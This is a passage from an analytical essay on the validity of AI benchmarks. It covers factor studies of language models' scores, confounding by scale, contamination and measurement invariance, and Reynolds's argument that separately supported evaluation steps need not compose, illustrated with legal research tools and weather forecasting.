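Freiesleben wants researchers to start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, but admits that relations found among people's abilities may not hold among machines' abilities. Researchers can begin to test whether they do, because thousands of language models have now taken the same benchmarks.

### Factor studies of benchmark scores

The usual method is factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many tests with a few unobserved quantities, called factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied it to language models released between 2020 and 2023. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) tried to fit part of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory to a larger sample of models.

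In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed thousands of openly available models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) examined how the correlations changed as models improved. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) measured the overlap among ten popular benchmarks before proposing new tests.

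| Study | Models | Tests | Result | Treatment of model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, together 82% of the variance | Correlated with the factors afterwards |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor (66%) and a smaller one for knowledge and reading | Correlated with the factors afterwards |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Five factors, three of them large | Built into the analysis |
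| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One component (90%) | Removed the trend in release dates instead |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor (75%) | Not included in the factor analysis |

People's scores on different mental tests correlate at about .45 to .50 on average, and a general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance. Language models' scores correlated more strongly, averaging .56 in Burnell's data, .64 in Kearns's and .73 in Ilić and Gignac's. The percentages in the table are not strictly comparable, because Krakauer's method counts some of the variance specific to each test as shared. For five tests that all correlate at .5, it would give 60%, while a factor analysis would give 50%.

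High positive correlations fit the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, but they would also fit many other theories. In a more demanding check, Ilić and Gignac assigned their 12 tests to four of the theory's abilities (fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialized knowledge) and placed a general factor above them. This structure fitted only if two of the four abilities had negative variance, which is impossible. They then tried other structures until one fitted acceptably, with a general factor and a single group that merged knowledge with reading. Cronbach and Meehl would have wanted them to test the revised version on fresh data. Ilić and Gignac repeated the analysis on two larger samples and got similar results, but all three samples came from the same set of 2,415 models.

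Some correlations did not fit the planned structure. HellaSwag, a reasoning test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, correlated .95 with a reading test but only .45 and .58 with the other two reasoning tests, both mathematical. Two sets of questions from the same elementary maths exam, assigned to different abilities, correlated just .35. Each correlated more strongly with questions on law, business ethics and philosophy (.65 and .55).

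These results may count against the theory or only against the labels on the tests. Ilić and Gignac classified HellaSwag as a test of fluid reasoning, while Burnell and colleagues classified it as a test of domain knowledge. Both studies classified GSM8K, the set of grade-school maths problems, as a reasoning test, but Krakauer groups it with computer programming as routine "execution" rather than reasoning. If researchers can't agree which tests measure reasoning, a failed prediction about reasoning is hard to interpret.

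### Holding scale fixed

Neither Ilić and Gignac nor Burnell and colleagues tested working memory or emotional intelligence. Their results therefore can't show whether Freiesleben's own example holds, that reasoning should correlate with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence. Even with good tests of all three, researchers would face a difficulty, which some invented numbers can illustrate.

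Suppose that, across many language models, reasoning correlates .85 with working memory and .72 with emotional intelligence. The second prediction has clearly failed. But bigger models with more training tend to do better at everything. Suppose scale, the amount of computing power used in training, correlates .90 with reasoning and .80 with each of the other two. The correlation between abilities $a$ and $b$ among models of the same scale $s$ is the partial correlation:

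$$r_{ab\cdot s} = \frac{r_{ab}-r_{as}\,r_{bs}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{as}^2)(1-r_{bs}^2)}}$$

For reasoning and working memory this gives (.85 − .72)/.26, or about .50. For reasoning and emotional intelligence it gives (.72 − .72)/.26, which is 0. Both predictions now hold. Two teams could therefore use the same scores and report opposite conclusions about whether the network holds.

Should researchers remove the effect of scale, or is it part of the general ability they want to measure? Tests of children raise a similar question. A psychologist who tested children aged 5 to 15 together would find that almost every ability correlates with every other, because older children do better at nearly everything. Comparing children of the same age removes that effect. But a 15-year-old reasons better than a 5-year-old, and a score adjusted for age would hide the difference.

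A smaller correlation after the adjustment also doesn't show that the general ability isn't real. Suppose scale raises a real general ability, which is the only thing connecting reasoning with working memory. If each of the two correlates .9 with the general ability, and the general ability correlates .9 with scale, then reasoning and working memory correlate .81 with each other and .81 with scale. Holding scale fixed reduces their correlation to .45, even though scale affects both only through the general ability.

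Whether to control for scale depends on the claim. A company that says its large model reasons better than a small one has no reason to control for it. But if the company says its benchmark measures reasoning in particular, rather than whatever improves with more training, it needs correlations that remain after controlling for scale. In both cases, researchers should include scale in the network before they see the scores, so that they can't choose the analysis that gives the answer they want.

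### What happened when researchers removed size or time

Kearns argues that the general factor in earlier studies was mostly a proxy for scale. The data came from 19 groups of puzzles and language questions in a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. When Kearns removed the part of each score predicted by a model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), the average correlation fell from .64 to .48, and the largest component's share of the total variance fell from about 62% to 49%. Parameter count therefore explains some of the overlap, but not most of it.

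Kearns's main argument is a comparison of two factor analyses. In the simpler one, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tests shared. In the other, which included parameter count, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%, and Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was illusory. But the second analysis also transformed the scores, to allow for the S-shaped curve they tend to follow as models get larger. When Kearns transformed the scores but left out parameter count, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. So the transformation broke up the dominant factor, and adding parameter count changed very little.

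On the usual measures of absolute fit, the version without size did slightly better. The version with size did better on two measures that weigh fit against complexity, but because size helps to predict scores, comparing versions on those two measures favours any that include it.

Parameter count is also a poor measure of scale, because it leaves out how much data a model was trained on. In Kearns's data, it explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task. Controlling for an imperfect measure of scale removes only part of scale's effect. In the invented example, reasoning and emotional intelligence were unrelated once scale was fixed. But if researchers had only a rough measure that correlated .8 with true scale, the partial correlation would be about .49, and they would wrongly conclude that the two abilities were linked. Imperfect measurement may also explain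 some of the correlation that remained in Kearns's data.

Krakauer instead removed the trend in scores across release dates, since newer models are usually better. The largest component fell from 90% to 77%, again a modest reduction. Krakauer also subtracted the largest component itself and found that the remaining correlations averaged −.24. Krakauer interprets this as evidence of specialized abilities that the general factor had hidden, but the average means little. The five tests depended almost equally on the component, so each model's five leftover scores had to add up to roughly zero, and five equally variable numbers with a fixed sum correlate at −.25 on average, whatever the tests measure. The correlations between individual pairs of tests are more informative, with hard maths still correlating with hard science questions (.59) and grade-school maths with programming (.53).

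Differences in training provide better evidence that language models have more than one ability. In Burnell and colleagues' data, models trained to follow instructions scored higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of .44) and lower on predicting the next word of ordinary text (−.50). A single ability that grows with scale would not produce correlations with opposite signs. Both figures are rough because the data cover 29 models, and the three-factor solution fit poorly by the usual standards.

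### Which models belong in the sample

Psychologists who calibrate a test for adults know which population they are sampling, but there is no agreed definition of the population of language models. Correlations between tests depend heavily on which models a study includes. Suppose half the models in a sample average 30% on two tests and the other half average 80%. Within each half, scores on each test have a standard deviation of about 10 points, and the two tests are uncorrelated. Across the whole sample, the tests will still correlate at .86.

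Krakauer's results may show this effect in reverse. The largest component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later ones. This could mean that developers had begun to specialize, but Krakauer accepts that the groups, which contained eight, seven and four models, are too small to confirm it.

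Large samples have a different weakness. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the roughly 4,500 models on the leaderboard Kearns used are versions of a few pre-trained ones. A thousand models with a shared ancestor provide far less independent evidence than a thousand people would. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, which would keep weaker ones out of the sample.

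### Scoring models on a list of human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) used the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory for a different purpose. They define artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and give up to ten points for each of ten abilities. Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory, is a co-author. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57.

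| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

Long-term storage means learning something new and keeping it, such as a user's preferences from one conversation to the next. Both models scored zero, while GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues call such profiles "jagged".

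Freiesleben cites the paper as a sign that language models may combine strong reasoning with weak working memory, which would conflict with the theory of human abilities. The table is weak evidence for that. Three of the four parts of the working memory score involve sound, images or combinations of them, so a model can lose points because it handles sound and images badly, however well it remembers text. Two models are also far too few to estimate a correlation. Hendrycks and colleagues use the theory as a list of abilities to test, but don't test the relations it proposes between them.

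Others have criticized how the scores are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, so a high score on one ability makes up for a zero on another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give both models zero. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) doubts that a system unable to retain anything new could count as generally intelligent, whatever its other scores. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, which is a reasonable aim, but the weights don't come from the human data behind the theory.

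*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with naming a precise comparison group. It also points out that the definition doesn't specify whether a system qualifies if it can do all these things only when someone prompts it.

"General" also has two meanings in this debate. Hendrycks and colleagues mean a level of ability. For psychologists, as Ilić and Gignac explain, general intelligence is a pattern of correlations that appears at every level of ability. A group of very weak language models could therefore have a strong general factor, while a single model can't have one, however good it is.

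### When the correlations hold and behaviour doesn't follow

The best example of a network of relations found in people that also appeared in language models comes from research on attitudes. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 language models three established questionnaires, on sexism, racism and moral values. Based on studies of people, they expected racism to go with sexism, respect for authority to go with "benevolent" sexism (the belief that women are pure and need men's protection), and concern for fairness to go with less hostility to women. The models' scores showed these relations.

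Under convergent analysis, this would count in favour of the questionnaires, but the sample is too small for a precise estimate. With 17 models, a correlation of .5 has a 95% interval from about 0 to .8.

Jung and colleagues then gave the same models everyday tasks that should reveal these attitudes. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white people who were moving to a city, and advised people facing moral dilemmas. For sexism and racism, the correlations between questionnaire scores and behaviour were negative, ranging from weak to strong. A company that picked the model with the least sexist answers might therefore get more stereotyped letters. The moral questionnaire didn't predict the models' advice.

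The measures of behaviour also have limits. The researchers scored the letters by counting words associated with gender stereotypes, and they used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge the advice. People don't always act on their stated attitudes either. But these questionnaires are useful with people because their answers give some indication of how they behave, whereas the language models' answers were misleading.

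The three questionnaires may correlate because developers train models to reject openly prejudiced statements, which would change the answers to all three but not the models' writing habits. Tests of ability could correlate for a similarly superficial reason, such as a shared multiple-choice format. A network therefore needs links to behaviour outside the tests. Even a well-supported network may fail for new tasks or systems, as Reynolds (2026) warns in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*.

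### Measurement invariance and contamination

Sühr and colleagues object to giving human tests to AI because researchers calibrated the tests on people, and the scores may mean something else for a machine. They compare the practice to attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot is dead. They don't claim to know that language models lack intelligence or personality.

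Psychologists check for this problem when they take a test from one group of people to another. In the simplest version, the score on question $i$ depends on the trait $\xi$ as follows:

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the score of someone with $\xi = 0$, $\lambda_i$ is the loading (how much the score rises with the trait), and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. A test has measurement invariance if test-takers with the same $\xi$ have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. A weaker form requires only equal loadings across groups, which may be enough for comparing correlations but not for comparing levels. Reading Hendrycks's scores as human-level reasoning or memory therefore requires the stronger form.

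Contamination, where test questions or answers get into a model's training data, can destroy both forms. Suppose people's scores on a puzzle test follow 50 + 10$\xi$, where $\xi$ is ability in standard deviations from the human average. A model that has memorized most of the answers might follow 85 + 2$\xi$. If it scores 85, its ability is only average, while a person with that score would be 3.5 standard deviations above average. The model's score also rises by only 2 points for each standard deviation of ability, compared with 10 for people.

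Contamination can raise or lower the correlations between tests. If one developer trains on the answers to a single test, that test will correlate less with the others. But if some models have seen the answers to many tests, those models will do well on all of them, and researchers may mistake the pattern for a general ability. Jung and colleagues guarded against memorized answers by rewriting every question. The models answered the reworded questions about as consistently as could be expected, but reversing the order of the answer options changed many of their answers.

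Invariance can also fail between two language models. MMLU, a large exam covering many subjects, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. In a simple average over those questions, a model that gains 10 percentage points in law can lose 50 in chemistry and still score higher. Sühr and colleagues find it absurd to say that extra training on legal questions has made such a model more intelligent. They accept the exam as a way to rank models but not as a measure of intelligence.

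Some comparisons with people are so easy to pass that passing them proves little. On a personality questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5, half the questions might be reversed, so that agreeing with them lowers the score. A program that answers 4 every time would score 4 on one half and 2 on the other, an average of 3. Human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the program would appear to have an ordinary human personality.

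### Validating one intelligence test by another

Sühr and colleagues imagine a benchmark called IntelliBench, whose developers say that it measures general intelligence because models that do well on other intelligence benchmarks also do well on it. This argument is circular unless someone has validated the other benchmarks. If they measure training compute instead, the high correlation is evidence that IntelliBench does too. Adding more unvalidated benchmarks doesn't solve the problem, however closely their scores correlate.

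Researchers could avoid the problem by defining machine intelligence as training compute, but Sühr and colleagues think this would mislead everyone who knows the word from its human use. They want developers who use such words to show strong correlations with indicators of the human trait, so that the claim makes sense within the networks established for people. Otherwise, they want developers to define new traits on which language models actually differ.

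Freiesleben defends networks of human abilities for a similar reason, since they keep words like "reasoning" close to their ordinary use. He also warns against simply reusing human tests, so the two positions are closer than the title of Sühr's paper suggests. Both treat the relations among human abilities as a standard that a claim about language models has to meet, and neither assumes that the models meet it.

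Kearns disagrees with this starting point and argues that researchers should build up from the scores, because nobody can transfer a whole system of human abilities to machines without distorting it. But researchers still have to name the resulting factors. Kearns describes one by the tasks that depend on it, including detecting sarcasm and judging causes. Readers will understand any such name in its human sense, so starting from the data only postpones Freiesleben's problem.

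His argument is a good reason to test the human relations first, but not to expect them to hold. So far, language models' scores correlate positively, as the human theory predicts, but the only attempt in these studies to fit several of the theory's separate abilities failed. The researchers had sorted the tests by judgment, and nine of the 12 came from a single exam, so the failure doesn't rule out the theory.

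Researchers can do experiments with language models that psychologists can't do with people. Sühr and colleagues suggest holding the training data constant, or giving every model the same practice on a task before the test. Researchers could also train several models of the same size on equal amounts of data and give half of them extra practice in working memory. If the models with extra practice then became better at unfamiliar reasoning problems but not at recognizing emotions, neither scale nor the choice of models could explain the result.

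## Do separately supported steps add up to a supported conclusion?

Researchers rarely follow a benchmark score all the way to its consequences in one study. A developer reports the score, another team tests a product that uses the model, and someone else measures how well people catch the product's mistakes. A buyer then has to put the results together. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds accepts the argument-based account of validity but points out that the buyer can have good evidence for each step and none for the combination. This is the non-composition principle:

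$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1)\wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2)\not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2\circ C_1)$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ are inferences, and $C_2\circ C_1$ is $C_1$ followed by $C_2$. Warr means that the evidence is strong enough for the intended use.

### Goodman's emeralds

Even a single step beyond the evidence can lead to different conclusions. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if first examined before a certain future date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The two descriptions fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for the first emerald examined after that date.

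Benchmark scores leave the same kind of choice open. Suppose a model gets 90% of a set of legal questions right, and each question comes with the documents needed to answer it. The model may be good at legal reasoning, at answering questions about documents it is given, or only at recognizing patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit the score, but they imply different results when a lawyer asks the model to find the documents itself. Testing the model on a few dozen requests without documents might therefore distinguish between them, even though a thousand more questions of the original kind wouldn't.

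A claim is projectible if extending it to new cases is justified. To judge this, Goodman preferred words that people had already used in successful predictions. Reynolds asks evaluators to state which new cases a claim covers and to test the differences most likely to make it fail, rather than relying on a single rule. Adding more subjects to a benchmark doesn't settle whether a claim is projectible, because high scores in law, maths and programming fit both the hypothesis of general ability and the hypothesis that a model does well on short, self-contained tasks in familiar formats.

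### Seven checks

Two studies can be joined only if one starts from the result of the other. Broad terms such as "legal tasks" or "the model" can hide a mismatch. Reynolds therefore describes each study's starting point and result by the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. He uses five checks to compare these descriptions, and two more to determine whether support carries over from one study to the other when the descriptions match.

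| Check | What has to hold | How it can fail in legal research |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Both studies concern the same system | One tested a language model, the other a product that adds a search tool |
| Population | The same rule decides which cases count | Self-contained exam questions in one, disputed client requests in the other |
| Conditions | The settings match | Reviewers had different instructions |
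| Outcome | The first study delivers the quantity the second one uses | Correct answers in one, faulty memos in the other |
| Period | The dates match | A test last spring, a claim about next winter |
| Assumptions | What one study assumes also holds in the other, including anything that changes the size of an effect | Reviewers catch some kinds of mistake more easily than others |
| Dependence and uncertainty | Shared data and margins of error carry over into the combined result | Someone counts 20 outputs from one model as evidence about 20 models |

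A mismatch doesn't rule out the conclusion, but someone has to supply evidence that the conclusion holds despite it. In one of Reynolds's examples, one study finds that a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it is given the documents, and another finds that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product that searches for its own documents. If the search misses a controlling case (one that the court has to follow) on 20% of requests and the lawyers don't search again, a fifth of the finished memos have a serious defect, even though both results are true. Neither study tested for missing cases, so multiplying .90 by .99 would give a meaningless number.

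### When the studies match and the prediction still fails

Suppose one study measures how often systems with different benchmark scores produce defective drafts, and another measures how often defects survive review by a lawyer. Write $s$ for a system's benchmark score, $d$ for the state of a draft and $m$ for the state of the final memo. Within one population of systems and requests, the chance of each final result for a given score is

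$$p(m\mid s)=\sum_{d} p(d\mid s)\,p(m\mid d,s)$$

The drafting study gives $p(d\mid s)$. The review study usually gives only $p(m\mid d)$, the result of review for a given kind of draft, averaged over all systems. The formula requires $p(m\mid d,s)$, which may differ between systems. Substituting the average is justified if $m$ is independent of $s$ given $d$, meaning that the system's benchmark score doesn't help predict the result of review once the state of the draft is known. Multiplying the correlations between GPQA and medical diagnosis required a similar assumption.

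The assumption fails if better systems make mistakes that are harder to see. Reynolds describes such a case, and a hypothetical example shows how much it can matter. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of invented citations but only 20% of omitted authorities (cases or statutes that a draft should have cited). Each system writes 100 drafts, with at most one defect per draft.

| | High-scoring system | Low-scoring system | Both |
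|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Omitted authorities | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Defects that reviewers catch | 3.5 | 36.5 | 40 |
| Remaining defects, predicted from the average catch rate | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Remaining defects, actual | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10 |

Reviewers catch 40 of the 50 defects, or 80%. Applying that rate to both systems predicts that 2 defects will remain in the high-scoring system's memos and 8 in the other's. The actual figures are 6.5 and 3.5, so the system with the better score and far fewer faulty drafts produces worse memos. The predicted total of 10 is correct, so checking it wouldn't reveal the mistake.

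All five descriptions match, because both studies cover the same systems, requests, settings, dates and defects. One could object that "defect" was too coarse an outcome, and that this is therefore another mismatch. Reynolds accepts that recording the two kinds of defect separately would make this a mismatch, and regards doing so as a good way to repair the argument. The prediction for the high-scoring system is then $.02\times.05+.08\times.80=.065$, or 6.5 per 100. But splitting the defects this way takes some knowledge of how lawyers review drafts, and comparing descriptions wouldn't have led anyone to do it.

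The catch rates of 95% and 20% are made up, but there are good reasons to expect real rates to differ. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, notes that a reviewer can look up a suspicious citation, but nothing in a draft shows that a relevant case was left out. The only way to find the missing case is to repeat the research. Williams also reports that existing studies of legal AI measure how often tools fail but not how likely people are to notice, so nobody has real figures to put in the formula. Software may widen the difference. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, and OpenAI's GPT-5 found 84.4% of them. A firm that used such a checker would remove more false citations, so omissions would make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

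### What happened with commercial legal research tools

In 2023 and 2024, legal publishers promoted AI tools that search a database of real legal documents before answering. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said its product avoided hallucinations (false output) by relying on trusted content. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found that the companies had published no evidence with these claims, so they tested the products. They registered 202 legal questions in advance, ran them between March and May 2024, and marked the answers by hand.

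They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. By this standard, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one question in six. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated on a third. All three did better than GPT-4 without a database, so searching real documents helped. But the companies had drawn a conclusion about the whole product's answers from a fact about one component, the database.

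The word "hallucination" also changed meaning. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed, it linked to a real case by another judge. The citation was "hallucination-free" in the sense that the case existed. The researchers consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to read the case to notice them.

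Reynolds uses the study as a real example of the gap between invented citations and omitted authorities, but the study supports only part of that comparison. Ask Practical Law AI gave "incomplete" answers to 62% of the questions, and Reynolds treats these answers as omissions. But Magesh and colleagues used "incomplete" for refusals, irrelevant answers and correct answers without citations. A lawyer can see at once that a tool has refused to answer. An answer that cited one relevant case and missed a more important one could still count as accurate, so the study doesn't show how often authorities were missing.

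The test date matters too. LexisNexis told Law360 that its own data suggested a much lower rate (*Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*). In April 2026, LLRX warned that the researchers seem to have tested older versions of the products (*“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?*). That is a good reason not to quote the 2024 rates for today's tools, but it doesn't show that the problem has gone away. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

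### A law firm's own test

Reynolds works through the audit for an imaginary law firm in Ontario. The firm is considering a product that searches its legal database and drafts one-page memos on two questions in employment law: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice of dismissal is reasonable. The developer reports a high score for legal reasoning, but it tested only the underlying model, using questions that came with their documents.

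The firm takes 200 past requests of each kind. Before anyone sees the drafts, two lawyers list the authorities that each memo must cite. Other lawyers then score every memo before and after review. The firm decides in advance to accept a use only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the final memos are defective, and if no citation in them leads nowhere. It also repeats the test with irrelevant but similar cases added to the search results. The results are invented:

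| Request | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | 95% bound on the final rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | Defeated |
| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | At least 8.41% | Defeated |

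With ordinary search results, review reduced the number of defective memos by 97% for termination clauses but by only 65% for notice periods, so a combined figure of 79% would describe neither accurately. The firm could let its lawyers use the product for termination clauses if it kept the same review and software version. It would have to test again after an update, and would still have to weigh costs, confidentiality and its professional duties.

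None of this shows that the developer's benchmark predicts anything. The firm tested one product, so the benchmark score was the same for all 400 requests and couldn't explain why some memos were worse than others. To find out whether systems with higher scores produce memos with fewer defects, somebody would have to run several systems on the same requests.

### Composition, convergence and replacement

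The firm's study is an example of what Reynolds calls replacement. The study provides direct evidence from where the model is used, so the firm doesn't need the inference from the benchmark and doesn't have to decide whether the model can reason about law. The benchmark may still have helped the firm choose which products to test.

In composition, one study's conclusion becomes the next study's premise, as when benchmark scores predict defects in drafts and those defects predict defects in final memos. All seven checks apply to such a chain. In convergence, several studies independently support the same claim. For example, a benchmark, an expert's assessment and an experiment might all suggest that a model reasons well. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they share questions or training data. It also doesn't extend to other claims. Jung and colleagues gave language models several questionnaires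 on prejudice, and the results agreed with one another but didn't predict how the models behaved.

People often describe all three as "a benchmark plus local validation". A vendor could cite the firm's results as proof that the benchmark works, even though the firm would have reached the same decision without the benchmark. Replacement is usually the best choice for a single buyer, but it's expensive, and the result is weak evidence about other firms. Reynolds suggests a cheaper version for small firms: a modest check of closed files, a trial period in which nobody relies on the output, and a log of mistakes. This evidence would justify only a narrower use.

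### What an average leaves out

The review example could be repaired only because somebody had recorded the two kinds of defect separately. Published scores often don't allow this. Suppose a developer tests a model on $N$ questions, then adds irrelevant text to each one and tests it again. If $\delta_i$ is the change in the score on question $i$, the average change and the average size of the changes are

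$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i \qquad\qquad \mathrm{INS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\delta_i|$$

Reynolds compares three sets of 100 questions. In set A, no score changes. In set B, 50 scores rise by .20 and 50 fall by .20. In set C, no score changes, but the model does very badly on ten questions both times, with an expected loss of .80 on each. $L$ is zero for all three sets. INS is .20 for B and zero for A and C. A buyer who worries about serious mistakes needs to tell A from C, but no measure of change can do that, because the model does equally badly on those ten questions both times.

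Reynolds simulated a case like C, and the right statistics came close to the true values. The true change on the worst-changing tenth of questions was zero, and the estimate was .0013. The true loss on the riskiest tenth was .80, and the estimate was .7911. The simulation shows that the two quantities can be very different, but it doesn't show that they often are in practice. Real data provide some evidence of hidden changes like those in set B. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Over 32 comparisons in their data, the median net change was .0068, while the median size of the changes on individual questions was .0678, about ten times as large.

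Reynolds therefore wants developers to keep results for individual questions, along with the settings and the version of the model, and to let others check them. If the questions must stay secret, an independent auditor could do the checking.

### Does this add anything to Kane and Freiesleben?

Kane already requires an argument to be coherent and complete, so anyone who followed his method fully would have to state and support the assumptions that connect one study to another. Reynolds concedes this and doesn't claim to have found a gap in the theory. Reynolds replies that Kane's advice to look for the weakest link depends on the links forming a chain, which somebody has to check first when different organizations produce the evidence.

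Freiesleben and Zezulka's work suggests that the reminder is useful. They compare inferences to the spans of a bridge, where one failing span may bring down the whole bridge. Their own inferences appear to fit together, since generalization ends with a model's expected error on a benchmark and extrapolation starts from it. But part of their evidence for extrapolation is the ImageNot experiment, which concerns model designs rather than trained models. Checking the object would have caught the difference. The audit remains untested, though. Reynolds calls for studies of whether it improves users' decisions, and admits that someone can fill in every field and still have poor evidence.

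Freiesleben objects that the argument-based account doesn't explain what a word like "reasoning" means. Reynolds replies that the audit doesn't try to. A capability isn't one of the endpoints the audit compares, because it has no sample of cases, measured outcome or operating conditions. Even if a nomological network showed beyond doubt that a model reasons well, the law firm wouldn't know whether the search tool finds the right cases or whether its lawyers notice when the tool doesn't.

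This is correct, but Freiesleben would probably agree, since he wants separate evidence before anyone uses reasoning scores to choose a model to fill in tax forms. A good network could also make the audit easier. If researchers knew that reasoning scores predict success at legal research only when the documents are supplied, the firm would know to check cases where they are missing.

### Two related tools

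Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, borrow a statistical method from clinical trials for stating exactly what a study estimates. An "estimand" specifies the metric, the population, how the researchers obtain the data (including how they handle missing or inconsistent labels), and how they summarize the results. In one example, they repeatedly drew 2,000 neighbourhoods from a dataset of house values in 20,640 Californian neighbourhoods. They fitted a linear model and a decision tree to each sample and compared the two by cross-validation, which tests a model on data left out of its training. The linear model was much worse, with a typical error of about $200,000 against $74,000 for the decision tree. Cross-validation estimated both errors correctly on average, yet picked the worse model 75% of the time, probably because a few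 extreme neighbourhoods cause most of the linear model's error and most samples miss them.

Estimands make mismatches easier to see, but they don't by themselves connect the results of different studies. Even if one study perfectly estimates defects in drafts and another perfectly estimates how many defects reach clients, the two studies may not show how these quantities are related.

There is a more powerful method for causal claims. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2015) ask when researchers can transfer the result of an experiment to a population they can only observe. They draw the differences between the two populations in a "selection diagram", then derive whether the transfer is possible and which data it requires. In the review example, suppose a second firm's drafts differ only in their mix of defects, which is half invented citations and half omissions. Its reviewers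 would then catch $.5\times 95\%+.5\times 20\%=57.5\%$ of the defects, and nobody would have to repeat the experiment. If its reviewers were also busier, this calculation would no longer be enough. Reynolds advises using such methods for all causal claims.

### An illustration: from reanalysis to an operator's decision

The audit also applies to weather forecasts, although Reynolds doesn't discuss them. Suppose an electricity company in a mountain valley sees that a model has a low temperature error on WeatherBench 2. The company expects the model to forecast well for the valley, and therefore expects its costs to fall next winter.

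The step to the valley fails several checks. The benchmark covers the whole globe in 2020, while the company cares about one place next winter. The score also compares forecasts with a reanalysis, but the company's customers respond to the actual temperature. Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, measured this difference for seven machine learning models in India. The models' errors were 15% to 45% larger against readings from 458 weather stations than against ERA5. Part of the gap is the unavoidable difference between a single station and a grid cell. The choice of reference matters more in mountains. Wessel and colleagues found that models tuned to ECMWF's operational analysis clearly beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over mountains when scored against that analysis, but lost most of this advantage when scored against ERA5, which smooths out the terrain.

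Newer evaluations close some of these gaps. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) compares the model's live forecasts with weather station measurements from 1 July to 11 August 2026. The model's temperature and humidity errors were substantially smaller than those of ECMWF's machine learning ensemble. This evaluation is much closer to what the company needs, but six weeks of summer data are weak evidence of the model's accuracy in January.

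The step from forecast errors to costs can fail even if every description matches. Suppose the company knows from years of using a physics-based model that each tenth of a degree less error saves it €10,000 a winter. A machine learning model might reduce the average error by the same amount by forecasting mild days better, while smoothing out the cold extremes that cause most of the company's losses. The saving then depends on both the size of the error and which model made the forecast, just as the success of review depended on which system wrote the draft.

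The company could avoid both steps by replaying its purchases over the last few winters with archived forecasts from two or three leading models. It would need to repeat this whenever a developer replaced its model.
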